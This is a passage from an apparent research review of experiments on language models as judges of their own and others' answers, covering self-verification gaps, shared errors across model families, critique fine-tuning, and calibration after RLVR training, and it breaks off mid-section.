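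Song and colleagues came closer to measuring judging ability on its own by changing only the judge. When Llama-2 and Qwen-2 models judged answers from the same solver, larger judges produced larger gains, so the larger models were better judges. When the researchers kept the same judge and changed the solver, the gap was smaller for larger solvers, which left fewer errors for the judge to remove and probably made errors that were harder to detect.

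So a shrinking gap usually means that solving has improved, not that judging has worsened. However, fewer errors cannot by itself explain why the better solvers in Lu and colleagues' study accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers, because that share does not depend on how many wrong answers there are.

### Harder mistakes or the model's own mistakes

There are two likely reasons. A strong solver's mistakes may be hard for any judge to detect, or a model may be especially bad at detecting its own.

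*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily a model's blindness to its own mistakes can be confused with those mistakes being harder to find. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions to recent olympiad-level mathematics problems, and experts marked all 1,860 steps. Gemini detected errors less often in its own solutions than in the other models'. GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's mistakes were probably just harder to find.

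In the same study, the models judged their own steps correctly more often than they produced correct steps. Pandit and colleagues take this as a sign that checking is easier than solving, but the comparison favours judging. Since 58% of the steps were correct, a judge that accepted all of those and caught only one error in ten would be right 62% of the time, more often than the solvers, but would be nearly useless. Claude Sonnet 4 did accept most steps. GPT-5 was a much better judge, with a balanced accuracy of 86.5% over all the solutions.

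*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used questions about medical images to separate the two reasons. Six open models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters answered the questions. Each then judged wrong answers from all six, without being told which model had written them. The statistical analysis adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how easy each solver's errors were to accept.

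Even so, the odds that a judge accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when it had produced the answer itself. A judge that would accept half of another model's comparable errors would accept about 70 to 90% of its own. These models are therefore worse at catching their own mistakes, but they are similar in size and the subject is narrow, so the result doesn't show whether the problem grows as models improve.

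When Jin and colleagues hid the wrong answer and asked the model to solve the problem again, 79% of the new answers matched the old error or were compatible with it. A model that checks its answers by solving the problem again would therefore usually approve its own errors.

A more specific check worked somewhat better. The model compared its answer with a rival answer, identified a visible difference that would decide between them, and then checked the image for that difference without seeing either answer. As a result, it withdrew 24% of its mistaken approvals, but also 12% of its correct ones. The check was useful because the model had to answer a different and smaller question than the original.

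### Will judges from other families keep their advantage?

Lu and colleagues suggest choosing a judge that reasons differently from the solver. They used a program that represents texts as lists of numbers to measure how similar two models' solutions were in wording and content. Across 108 pairs of models from different families, judges accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions were more similar to their own, and verifier gain was lower for those pairs.

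A second measure, the probability the judge assigned to the solver's text, gave results in the same direction. But both measures include correct solutions. Two strong models may write similar solutions because both are usually right, and a strong solver leaves few errors to correct. This could explain part of the lower gain, but not the larger share of wrong answers accepted.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found, as Kim and colleagues did, that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after allowing for their higher accuracy. Harder questions raised the similarity only slightly, so difficulty does not explain much of the trend. If the trend continues, a supervisor that combines several strong models will get fewer independent opinions than it has models.

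Newer judges still share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, which are specialised for judging, at marking work against written criteria. The two kinds shared many errors, as did judges from different companies, and using each company's more capable version did not change this. Some of these shared errors may reflect disputed human marks, since two judges that give the same answer are both counted as wrong if the human mark differs.

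### Do newer models already check while they solve?

Lu and colleagues suggest another reason why self-verification brings only small gains, which is that newer models may already check their work while solving and so leave little for a separate check to find. Song and colleagues' results make this plausible, because the gap disappeared after repeated rounds of training that used the models' verdicts.

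To test this, Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "mistake", and counted a solution as self-checked if it contained any of them. 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's counted as self-checked, compared with only 1 to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The Qwen3 and DeepSeek families also gained least from self-verification.

This count has several weaknesses. Longer solutions have more chances to contain a phrase. A phrase that turned up at random once every 5,000 tokens would appear in 6% of 300-token solutions and 80% of 8,000-token ones. The word "wait" is also a poor sign of checking. In a similar count, *From Emergence to Control* (2025) found that it made up 97% of the supposed reflections in DeepSeek-R1's outputs. According to *Oops, Wait* (2026), models often use it to continue or change a line of reasoning before they reach an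 answer, and they use it to double-check mostly after they have reached one.

Two studies did more than count words, and both included Qwen3-8B and a DeepSeek model that Lu and colleagues had also tested. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to label every step in solutions to competition mathematics problems. Often a third or more of the steps were reflections on earlier reasoning, and in Qwen3-8B about 40 to 58% of these reflections rechecked an earlier result. The newer models therefore check their work often, but 85 to 95% of the rechecks only confirmed what the model had already written.

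In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied what models do after reaching their first full answer. In eight models, over 90% of the later reflections left the answer unchanged, whether right or wrong, and generally fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. This extra reasoning used 17 to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points.

These results weaken the idea that frequent checking removes most of the errors a model could find, but they don't refute it. If most results are right, most checks should confirm them, and the few that lead to corrections can still matter. If a third of the steps in a 100-step solution are reflections, Long and colleagues' figures imply 13 to 19 rechecks and about one to three corrections. Kang and colleagues would not count corrections made before the first full answer. Even so, the gain they found, 1.4 to 3.5 points, is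 similar to what Qwen-2 models gained from a separate check, although the problems were different.

An error in a newer model's final answer may therefore have already passed several of the model's own checks, in which case another check is unlikely to catch it. This supports a modest version of Lu and colleagues' explanation. But Qwen3 and DeepSeek are also stronger solvers, so they have fewer errors left to remove, and a comparison of four model families cannot separate the two effects.

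The clearest test would be to stop a model from checking while it solves and see whether a separate check then helps more. Long and colleagues did part of this by interrupting rechecks that past examples suggested were unnecessary, which saved up to 20% of the tokens without lowering accuracy. But they tried to keep the useful checks, so their result cannot show what would happen without any.

Reflection may help models mainly as training data. Kang and colleagues trained two small models on solutions that returned to the same answer several times, and the models' final accuracy was 4.05 points higher than after training on solutions that stopped at the first answer. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points, and later corrections for 0.3.

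### Puzzles, mathematics and remembered facts

How much checking helps also depends on the task. Lu and colleagues found the largest verifier gains in mathematics, Sudoku and 3-SAT logic puzzles, and smaller ones in general knowledge, science questions and matrix multiplication. Tasks that were easier to solve were usually easier to judge, but the gain from self-verification did not depend on how easy a task was.

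A model may be too weak to check answers to a task even when checking is easy in theory. Song and colleagues gave Qwen-2 models 288 four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. The three smaller models solved about 2% or fewer, and selecting answers by their verdicts did not help. The 72-billion-parameter model solved 8.8%, and selecting answers by its verdicts raised this to 25.8%. The gap was much larger for the better solver because the smaller models could hardly solve or check the puzzles. The researchers suggest that models see many examples of checked mathematics during pretraining but few of checked Sudoku puzzles.

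Trivia questions showed almost no gap at any model size. Qwen-2 models answered 14% correctly with 1.5 billion parameters and 41% with 72 billion, but using their verdicts never raised that share by as much as one percentage point. This fits the earlier claim that answering and checking need the same stored fact, which is also how Song and colleagues explain the result.

Davidson and colleagues nevertheless found a clear gap for facts. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and trained eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on sentences stating these facts. The models learned to judge statements about the facts before they could give the answers themselves. With more training, answering usually caught up, but one small Phi-4 model still had a gap at the end.

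The two findings are compatible because the models judged different kinds of wrong answers. Davidson and colleagues gave models wrong answers to judge, whereas Song and colleagues had models judge their own, which the models were likely to find plausible. A model may reject a false claim about a fact it half remembers and still accept the false answer it would have given. Judging also has a higher baseline than answering, since a guessed verdict is right half the time.

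Davidson and colleagues tested whether larger models behave similarly by asking GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models about lottery numbers, basketball scores and share prices from 2002 to 2024. They expected the web to contain least about the lottery and most about share prices, and more about recent years than older ones. Where coverage was poor, the models could neither answer the questions nor judge answers to them. With somewhat more coverage, they could judge answers but often not produce them, and with good coverage they could do both.

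For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score only 50% of the time, but it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. If two people disagreed about a score and one was right, the model would therefore accept only the correct claim 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88) and only the wrong one 2.4% of the time. Otherwise it would accept both or neither. More reasoning did not close the gap between giving scores and checking them, and smaller versions of the models had wider gaps.

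For facts, the gap narrows when a model learns to produce answers it could already recognise. The gap widened again when Davidson and colleagues went on to train their models on unrelated facts, because the ability to give the earlier answers collapsed while the ability to judge them declined more slowly.

Changing a fact had a different effect. After training on a new answer, the models gave it instead of the old one, but as judges they accepted both. The training sentences did not include any statement that the old answer was now wrong. Large models showed some signs of the same problem with weekly music charts. As judges, they were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same chart position a week earlier or later than at rejecting another song from the top ten.

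## Training one ability and measuring the other

Only training experiments can show whether improving one ability improves the other. Chen and colleagues started with versions of Qwen2.5 that had 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and were already trained to follow instructions. They trained one copy of each model to solve problems and another to judge answers. Both copies trained on the same mathematics problems for 1,000 steps, with 128 tasks per step.

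The judging copy first attempted each problem eight times. The researchers discarded the problems it failed every time and drew a balanced set of right and wrong solutions from a wide range of the remaining problems. The model could earn a reward only for its verdicts on these solutions. The solutions it had to judge changed as the model changed during training.

The researchers then tested how well every copy solved six sets of mathematics problems. The table gives the average share of right answers, and its last three rows cover copies that practised both tasks:

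| Training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving only | 20.2% | 28.5% | 38.9% |
| Judging only | 21.7% | 29.5% | 38.4% |
| Both in every step | 21.1% | 28.5% | 37.2% |
| Judging first, then solving | 21.6% | 29.1% | 38.7% |
| Alternating phases | 22.7% | 29.4% | 40.3% |

Models that had only practised judging solved problems about as well as models that had practised solving. At 1.5B parameters, the judging copy did better on all six sets. At 7B, it did better on three, worse on two and about equally well on one. Its worst result was on AIME25, a set of 30 competition problems, where it scored 11.7% and the solving copy scored 18.1%. That is a difference of about two problems, but the average weights every set equally. Without AIME25, the judging copy would lead by 43.8% to 43.1%, so the two 7B copies are best regarded as tied.

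### Did either kind of training improve solving?

Two copies can tie because both improved, neither did, or both got worse. To tell these apart, we need the scores of the untrained models, which the comparison above does not include.

For the 1.5B model, some of these scores come from a different test, in which the model answered each problem 32 times and its most common answer was scored. On the three largest sets, solving training raised the score by 1 to 2 points and judging training raised it by 2 to 3.4 points. Judging training therefore did improve this model's solving, but the solving training it outperformed had helped only a little.

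The 7B model's results are more worrying. *VeriThinker* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same model scored 78.6% on MATH500 before either kind of training. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, it scored 70.9% after training on solving and 74.7% after training on judging. The two teams may have used different prompts or marked answers differently, so the lower scores do not prove that training did harm. But the tie at 7B is no evidence that practice at judging made the model a better solver.

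The same problem affects the claim that judging training makes reasoning more efficient. The 7B judging copy averaged 1,152 tokens per problem, about a quarter of the solving copy's 4,458. Chen and colleagues suggest that the judging copy had learned to check its work only when something was likely to be wrong. But in the other team's test on MATH500, the untrained model used 635 tokens, compared with 783 after judging training and 2,437 after solving training. Solving training probably caused most of the difference by making the answers longer.

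### Why practice at judging could help with solving

One possible reason is that the model practised solving while it was being trained to judge. It may have solved each problem again and compared its answer with the one it was judging. Correct working would then always earn a reward. Faulty working would usually lead it to reject the solution, which is the right verdict about half the time because half the solutions are wrong. The training would therefore improve solving too, but with a less reliable reward than training on solving directly.

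Chen and colleagues offer a different explanation, that the model learns to detect its own errors as it solves a problem. To test this, they took the 7B model's solutions to 1,545 problems and had GPT-4.1 rewrite the opening steps to contain mistakes. Models then had to continue from the faulty opening. A model trained to judge answers reached the right answer much more often than the untrained model, while one trained to solve problems did only marginally better.

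This is the study's best evidence that practice at judging improves an ability needed for solving, because the test includes an untrained model for comparison. A model could also succeed by ignoring the faulty opening and starting again, but that probably doesn't fully explain the result, since solving training should then have helped more than it did. The practical benefit is smaller than the test suggests, because ordinary solutions don't begin with planted mistakes.

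The 1.5B model's verdicts also became more useful after training on judging. Combining the vote over 32 answers with the model's own verdicts on those answers then raised the score from 55.2% to 56.4% on MATH500 and from 25.8% to 27.2% on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems. After training on solving, adding the verdicts lowered the MATH500 score from 54.2% to 53.0% and barely changed the OlympiadBench score.

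### Does practice at solving improve judging?

Chen and colleagues argue that the effect runs in one direction only, with judging practice improving solving but solving practice not improving judging. They had the models judge solutions by a small DeepSeek model, and these are the shares of verdicts that were right:

| Model | Before training | After solving training | After judging training |
|---|---|---|---|
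| 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% (+0.4) | 62.3% (+16.7) |
| 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% (−4.6) | 65.7% (+5.9) |
| 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% (+4.4) | 69.5% (+5.0) |

The results for the two smaller models support the claim, but those for the 7B model do not, because training it to solve tasks improved its judging almost as much as training it to judge did. The training curves that show no improvement when a model judges its own answers are from the 1.5B model, so the evidence for a one-way effect comes mainly from the smallest model.

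That model also started unusually low, at 45.6%, which is worse than guessing. It may have heavily favoured one verdict or often failed to give a usable one. Training on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions could correct both faults without making the model much better at finding errors. Balanced accuracy would help distinguish these possibilities, but the scores are plain accuracy.

Practice at solving tasks may also affect different kinds of judging differently. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) describes a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, trained by RLVR on mathematics, coding, science, instruction following and tool use. Training on all five together raised its score on AIME24, a mathematics test, from 56.0% to 81.2%. The researchers report that RLVR gave the model some ability to verify its own work, but that the combined training severely degraded its ability to verify the steps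 of the reasoning, as opposed to the outcome. Practice at tasks with several rounds of tool use had strengthened that ability.

Lu and colleagues compared base and post-trained models and found that self-verification was less useful in the post-trained ones, which is consistent with these mixed results. The effect of solving practice on judging seems to depend on the model, the training tasks and what the judge has to check. The evidence does not support a general rule that solving practice leaves judging unchanged.

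### Practising both tasks

Chen and colleagues tried three ways of combining training on solving and judging. In the first, every training step included both. In the second, the model trained on judging for 400 steps and then on solving for 600. In the third, it alternated between the two, and each judging phase used answers from the solving phase before it.

Alternating worked best of the three at every size and beat solving practice alone by 2.5 points at 1.5B, 0.9 at 3B and 1.4 at 7B. Putting both tasks in every step helped only the smallest model and lowered the 7B model's score by 1.7 points. The researchers attribute the advantage of alternating to keeping the two goals separate during training.

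Differences this small could come from chance variation between training runs. At 3B, judging practice alone did as well as alternating (29.5% and 29.4%). Although alternating improved the 3B model's average, its AIME25 score fell from 8.1% to 5.6%. Replacing some solving practice with judging practice probably did little harm and may have helped. Judging practice also takes computation that the number of steps doesn't reflect, because the model has to write solutions before it can judge them.

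### Learning to give verdicts without reasoning

If practice at judging helps only because models write out their own solutions as they judge, the benefit should disappear when they can't write them out. Chen, Ma and colleagues came close to testing this. They used supervised fine-tuning to train three DeepSeek models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, to judge about 350,000 solutions written by small models. After reading each solution, the model had to produce one of two fixed sentences, either approving every step or saying that there might be a mistake. These sentences contained no mathematics, so the models could not learn new methods by imitating them.

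The training was meant to shorten the models' reasoning, and it cut the number of tokens by 24 to 34%. Average accuracy on MATH500, AIME24 and AIME25 nevertheless rose:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 62.3% | 64.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 71.2% | 74.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 55.1% | 55.5% |

Accuracy fell slightly in three of the nine comparisons behind these averages. The 14B model went from 95.2% to 95.0% on MATH500, and the Llama model from 90.6% to 89.9% on MATH500 and from 30.1% to 29.7% on AIME25. The largest loss is three or four problems out of 500, so none is good evidence that judging practice harms solving. The researchers had more trouble keeping a reasoning model of about 1.5 billion parameters accurate. They attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which learning a new task overwrites what a network had learned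 before.

They also trained the 7B model on altered labels. When they swapped the two sentences, the model learned to approve wrong solutions and reject right ones, but it kept its accuracy in solving tasks and still gave shorter answers. Replacing the sentences with "North" and "South" gave the same result. Only random labels failed to shorten the answers. The benefit therefore came from learning to tell right solutions from wrong ones, whichever label stood for which.

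Another test examined when the model starts to recheck its work. The researchers took the openings of 50 correct solutions, each ending just before the model first wrote "Wait", and measured how probable that word was. Judging practice made it much less probable, but when the researchers planted an error, such as 3 × 7 = 27, the word was slightly more probable than in the untrained model. A model that had learned by imitating shorter solutions became less likely to write "Wait" with or without a planted error. *Oops, Wait* found that the word does not always introduce a check, but the different response to planted errors suggests that judging practice had made the model more selective about when to recheck.

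The published figures imply that the resulting 7B judge accepted about 25% of another model's wrong MATH500 solutions, although the researchers conclude that such judges rarely accept wrong ones. It also accepted about 92% of the right solutions, which gives a balanced accuracy of about 84%. Its overall accuracy was higher, at 88.4%, because 77% of the solutions were right.

### Imitating a teacher's critiques

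Written critiques carry much more information than verdicts, which makes it harder to say why training on them works. Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, took 50,000 questions with answers of uneven quality, mostly from mathematics and science, and had GPT-4o criticise each answer. They then trained models to reproduce the critiques. For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate answers in the usual way. These are average scores on six sets of mathematics problems:

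| Training text | DeepSeek-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3% | 37.4% | 37.8% |
| Original answers | 16.1% | 20.2% | 35.1% |
| Answers that GPT-4o judged correct | 21.8% | 38.2% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o's own answers | 24.0% | 36.8% | 50.4% |
| GPT-4o's critiques | 27.5% | 48.6% | 57.1% |

Imitating critiques worked best for all three models, but some of the gain may come from the mathematics in GPT-4o's critiques. The fairest comparison is therefore with training on GPT-4o's own answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 12.6 points from the answers and 19.3 from the critiques, a difference of 6.7 points. Qwen2.5-7B gained nothing from the answers and 11.2 points from the critiques. The share of the gain that comes from GPT-4o's knowledge therefore varies between models.

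A weaker teacher made the critiques less useful. With GPT-4o-mini as the critic, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 52.0% instead of 57.1%. That was still slightly better than the 50.4% it scored by imitating the stronger GPT-4o's answers, which suggests that the form of the text matters as well as the knowledge in it. The greater length of critiques explains little of their advantage, because using only short ones still gave 55.2%.

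Even if critiques are a better form of training data, the model may not have learned to criticise. A critique of a wrong answer shows a mistake and how to avoid it, so it may simply teach more mathematics per question. The training also helped even though some critiques were inaccurate. The researchers inspected 50 and found errors in about a fifth, such as missed mistakes and objections to correct steps.

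Wang, Yue and Chen also suggest that learning to criticise may conflict with learning to imitate solutions. Training on critiques alone gave a score of 57.1%. Adding 50,000 good worked solutions to the critiques lowered the score to 54.8%, and training on the solutions after the critiques lowered it to 51.6%. But the solutions alone gave only 49.7%, so both combinations scored between the critiques alone and the solutions alone. We would expect this if the solutions were just less useful training material. The evidence for a conflict would be stronger if a combination had scored lower than the solutions alone.

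### Six hundred critiques of one problem

When all the critiques used for training concern the same problem, the stronger models that wrote them can convey much less mathematics. In *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Nie and colleagues (2025) used a single problem about the pressure of wind on a sail. Ten open models wrote 100 solutions to it, seven stronger models criticised each solution, and the researchers kept 600 of the critiques. After training on these, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 42.2% on six sets of mathematics problems. Before training, it averaged 27.3% by the researchers' own measurement, or 32.2% by another team's more careful one, so the gain was 10 to 15 points.

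The sail problem cannot have taught the model enough mathematics to improve its score on hundreds of other problems. It asks for a wind speed V, where V³ = 2,048, so the correct answer is about 12.7 miles per hour. In the training critique that the researchers print as an example, the critic approves a solution that gives 12. The critic checks this answer by calculating 4 × 1,728 / 256 and gets 32, but the correct result is 27. If training on such critiques does improve the model's score on other problems, it must mostly be bringing out abilities that the model already had.

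Criticism may not be needed to bring them out, but imitating the teachers was not enough. After training on 600 correct solutions to the sail problem, written by the same seven teachers, the model's score fell to 22.9%. By contrast, reinforcement learning on one problem, without critiques or a teacher, had reached 40.2% in earlier work. For the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, it scored slightly higher than training on critiques (33.8% against 32.8%).

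The critiques' advantage over correct solutions may come from their variety. Correct solutions to one problem are much alike, whereas each critique addresses a different attempt. The score was about 38% instead of 42.2% when all 100 attempts came from a single model. If variety explains the advantage, critique data would still be useful, but the benefit wouldn't depend on learning to find faults.

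The 42.2% figure is also the best of four results. The researchers repeated the training with three other problems and got 37.9%, 38.7% and 36.3%. The average of all four is 38.8%, or 6.6 points above the more careful baseline. The researchers suggest that problems of medium difficulty work best because they produce a good mix of right and wrong attempts, but only one of the four problems was of medium difficulty.

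Qwen models may also be unusually easy to improve. Wang, Nie and colleagues cite a study in which even random or incorrect rewards raised the scores of Qwen2.5-Math models, though not those of Llama or OLMo models. Their own method improved Llama-3.2-3B by 4.2 points, less than it improved any of the Qwen models, and had mixed results on models that already reasoned well. Chen and colleagues tested only Qwen models, so the same doubt applies to their results.

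### Taking the teacher away

A cleaner way to isolate criticism is to have the model write its own critiques. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, had DeepSeek models answer mathematics problems and criticise their answers. They kept only critiques that proved correct when checked against the known answer, and trained the same model on them. Other copies trained on an equal amount of the model's own correct answers. These are average scores on three sets of mathematics problems and one of science questions:

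| Model | Untrained | Own correct answers | Own correct critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 42.0% | 41.7% | 42.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.5% | 59.1% | 61.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 68.1% | 68.6% | 69.8% |

Training on critiques still had an advantage without a teacher, but a much smaller one than when GPT-4o wrote the critiques. The 7B model scored 2.6 points higher than when it was trained on its own answers. This is probably an overestimate, because the researchers tried seven mixtures of critiques of right and wrong answers and reported the one that scored best on the test problems. The average score across the seven is 60.7%, which reduces the advantage to 1.6 points.

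Some of the remainder may come from solving. A critique of a wrong answer counted as correct only if it also reached the right answer, so these critiques included correct solutions to problems the model had just failed, while the model's own correct answers came only from successful attempts. Keeping only the part of each critique that names the error would better test whether criticism itself helps.

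On AIME24, the 7B model scored 60.2% in single attempts whether it was trained on its own critiques or on those of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Training on Wang, Yue and Chen's GPT-4o critiques, however, lowered its score from 55.6% to 44.8%, the clearest case here of critique training harming solving. The probable cause is that these critiques are brief, whereas this model normally reasons at length, so text that helps a model with little training in reasoning can disrupt one that already reasons well.

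### Do the trained critics write useful critiques?

If the trained models solve problems better because they learned to criticise, they should also have become better critics. Wang, Yue and Chen had their best model solve a problem, criticise its solution and try again if it found a fault, up to eight times. In most settings, this made the results slightly worse. On the MATH benchmark, with a little randomness in its output, the model scored 78.8% when it answered directly and 77.9% when it used its critiques. With no randomness, it scored 80.2% when it answered directly.

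One problem was to count the ways of pairing one of four bowls with one of four glasses. The model approved a solution that gave 1 and, on another attempt, rejected a solution that gave the right answer, 16. Training on 50,000 critiques had raised its average solving score by 19 points but did not make it a reliable critic of its own work. The gain therefore cannot depend on the model criticising its answers well.

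The results are better when the model criticises another model's answers. Wang, Song and colleagues took answers to the 30 AIME24 problems from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which had solved 7 of them, and had a DeepSeek 7B model criticise and correct them. The number of right answers afterwards was 6 before critique training, 10 after the model was trained on its own critiques, and 12 after it was trained on DeepSeek-R1's. Both trained versions repaired more wrong answers and spoiled fewer right ones than the untrained model.

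But the DeepSeek model could solve about 17 of the 30 problems by itself before training and 18 afterwards. As a critic, it did much worse than if it had ignored the other model's answers and solved the problems itself. Critique training reduced this loss but didn't remove it. Reading a wrong solution seems to mislead a capable solver, though somewhat less after practice at criticism.

### Overconfidence after solving practice

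Practice at solving tasks could also harm a model's assessment of its own answers without changing its verdicts. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to solve mathematics problems by RLVR and tracked how its calibration changed. They measured confidence both from the probabilities the model assigned to its own output and by asking it to state a number.

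On AIME24, the model's average confidence by the first measure rose from about 0.88 to more than 0.98, though even after training it solved only 42.5% of the problems. Over five sets of problems, the results were more mixed:

| Measure | From probabilities, before | From probabilities, after | Stated, before | Stated, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 49.0% | 60.4% | 46.4% | 57.4% |
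| Calibration error | 0.311 | 0.248 | 0.435 | 0.372 |
| Overconfidence | 0.312 | 0.362 | 0.426 | 0.363 |
| Separation of right from wrong | 0.796 | 0.749 | 0.609 | 0.532 |

To calculate the calibration error, the researchers sort answers into groups by confidence and average the difference between each group's confidence and its accuracy. Their overconfidence measure includes only the groups whose confidence is too high. By their formula, overconfidence is part of the calibration error and cannot exceed it, but after training the reported overconfidence is 0.362 and the calibration error is 0.248. The published overconfidence figures are probably averages over the overconfident groups alone, in which case they show how large the overconfidence is where it occurs, but not how common it is.

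Separation is the probability that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. It is the measure closest to judging, and it fell by both methods. After training, the model was less overconfident, but its stated confidence was almost useless for telling which of its answers were right. The two versions rated different answers, so part of the fall may be only because the trained model's remaining mistakes were harder to recognise.

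RLVR inherently tends to raise the first kind of confidence, because the reward doesn't favour spreading probability over several answers. Ma and colleagues prove that a model can achieve the highest expected reward by putting all its probability on one correct response. They also prove that when a model is overconfident but tends to be more confident in its correct responses, a change that improves accuracy works against calibration.

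The second proof assumes that the accuracy that confidence should match is fixed. Suppose half of a model's responses have a confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.5, and the other half have a confidence of 0.7 and an accuracy of 0.3. The model's average confidence is 0.80 and its accuracy is 0.40. If training raises the share of the first kind to three quarters, average confidence rises to 0.85 and accuracy to 0.45. The gap is still 0.40, but comparing the new confidence with the old accuracy, as the proof does, gives 0.45. In the experiment, accuracy rose enough for the overall calibration error to fall.

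Calibration is also a different ability from judging or criticism. A model that solves 60% of problems and always states 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Another model might give every right answer 99% confidence and every wrong one 95%. It would be badly calibrated, but a threshold of 97% would separate its right answers from its wrong ones perfectly. Neither model has to identify where a solution goes wrong, as a critique must. Rising overconfidence is therefore a reason to distrust a model's stated confidence, but it does not show that the model has become a worse critic.

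Calibration can also improve without lowering accuracy. Ma and colleagues had the model state its confidence after its answer. They used one reward to train only the reasoning and answer, and a separate calibration reward to train only the stated confidence. The model trained this way solved 60.8% of the problems, about as many as after ordinary RLVR, and had a calibration error of 0.128. Without the separation, accuracy fell to 57.3% and calibration error rose to 0.258.

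## Training both abilities in one model against known answers

Ma and colleagues got their best results when they used one reward to train the model's answers and another to train its stated confidence. Developers who want one model to both solve problems and judge solutions face a similar choice about how to combine rewards. Several teams have tried training both abilities through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), using test cases or an answer key to check both the answers and the verdicts. To show that practice at judging improves solving, they need to compare the result with a model trained only on solving, with the same amount of computation.

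### Replacing some solving practice with judging practice

In *Critique-Coder*, Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 models on about 23,000 programming problems. For 80% of the problems, the model wrote a program and its reward was the share of test cases the program passed. For the other 20%, it read another model's program and was rewarded only if its verdict was right. The model that supplied these programs solved 32% of the problems, compared with 44% for Qwen3-4B, so the gains cannot come from imitating a stronger teacher.

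These are average scores on five coding tests:

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8 | 48.0 |
| Solving only | 45.7 | 49.8 |
| 20% judging | 47.2 | 51.5 |
| 50% judging | 46.2 | not tested |
| Judging only | 44.5 | not tested |

All the trained versions used the same problems and made eight attempts at each task, so judging practice replaced solving practice instead of adding to it. The gains over training on solving alone are small, at 1.5 and 1.7 points. The researchers used one of the five tests, LiveCodeBench, to choose which version of each model to keep. Without that test, the gains are 1.2 and 1.9 points, so this choice does not explain them.

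Training the 4B model only on judging left it slightly worse than before training. Chen and colleagues found that training only on judging worked about as well as training only on solving, but in their study the models judged their own solutions to mathematics problems. Ruan and colleagues suggest that too much judging practice makes a model inclined to assess programs when it should be writing them. Their labels were also imperfect, because they counted a program as correct if it passed 80% of its tests.

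Even after training, the 4B model could not improve its score by judging its own finished programs. The researchers had it write ten programs per problem, give 64 verdicts on each, and submit the one with the most approvals. They conclude that practice at judging helps the model while it is still reasoning. As evidence, they report that it reasoned at greater length than the model trained only on solving, though the extra length could itself account for some of the gain.

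### Judging answers that the model has just written

A model can also practise judging the answers it writes during training. In *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model write several answers to each mathematics problem (a first-order rollout), then several critiques of an answer (a second-order rollout). The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0.7 for a critique with the right verdict.

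Whenever a model gave both right and wrong answers to a problem, the researchers stored one of each, and later training steps drew from these stored answers for the model to critique. Before reinforcement learning, the models had also learned the critique format from 1,339 examples by GPT-5.

| Measure and training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, before reinforcement learning | 7.1% | 13.3% | 41.6% |
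| Right answers, critiques only | 13.3% | 21.7% | 48.3% |
| Right answers, solving only | 31.7% | 40.4% | 56.7% |
| Right answers, both | 33.9% | 43.2% | 59.3% |
| Right verdicts, critiques only | 57.0% | 63.4% | 73.8% |
| Right verdicts, both | 59.6% | 65.6% | 78.6% |

Training on both tasks produced the best solvers and the best judges at every model size. The judging test had equal numbers of right and wrong answers. But the models trained only on critiques practised on a fixed set of answers collected in advance, while those trained on both tasks judged fresh ones. This may explain part of the difference in judging.

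Training on both tasks also used more computation. It used the same problems but took longer to reach its best results, which Yang and colleagues describe as trading computation for performance. Their result therefore shows that a model can learn more from a fixed set of problems, but not that practice at judging is a better use of computing time than more practice at solving.

The balance of right and wrong answers mattered almost as much as the critiques. When the researchers filled the store with randomly chosen answers, most of which were wrong, the 7B model solved 57.3% of the problems, barely more than when it had practised only solving. Its verdict accuracy fell to 74.9%.

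### A comparison with an equal number of attempts

Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, made a fairer comparison. They trained two versions of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 24,000 programming problems, with eight responses per problem. One version used all eight for solving. The other used four for solving and four for judging pairs of its own solutions, scoring each solution from 1 to 10.

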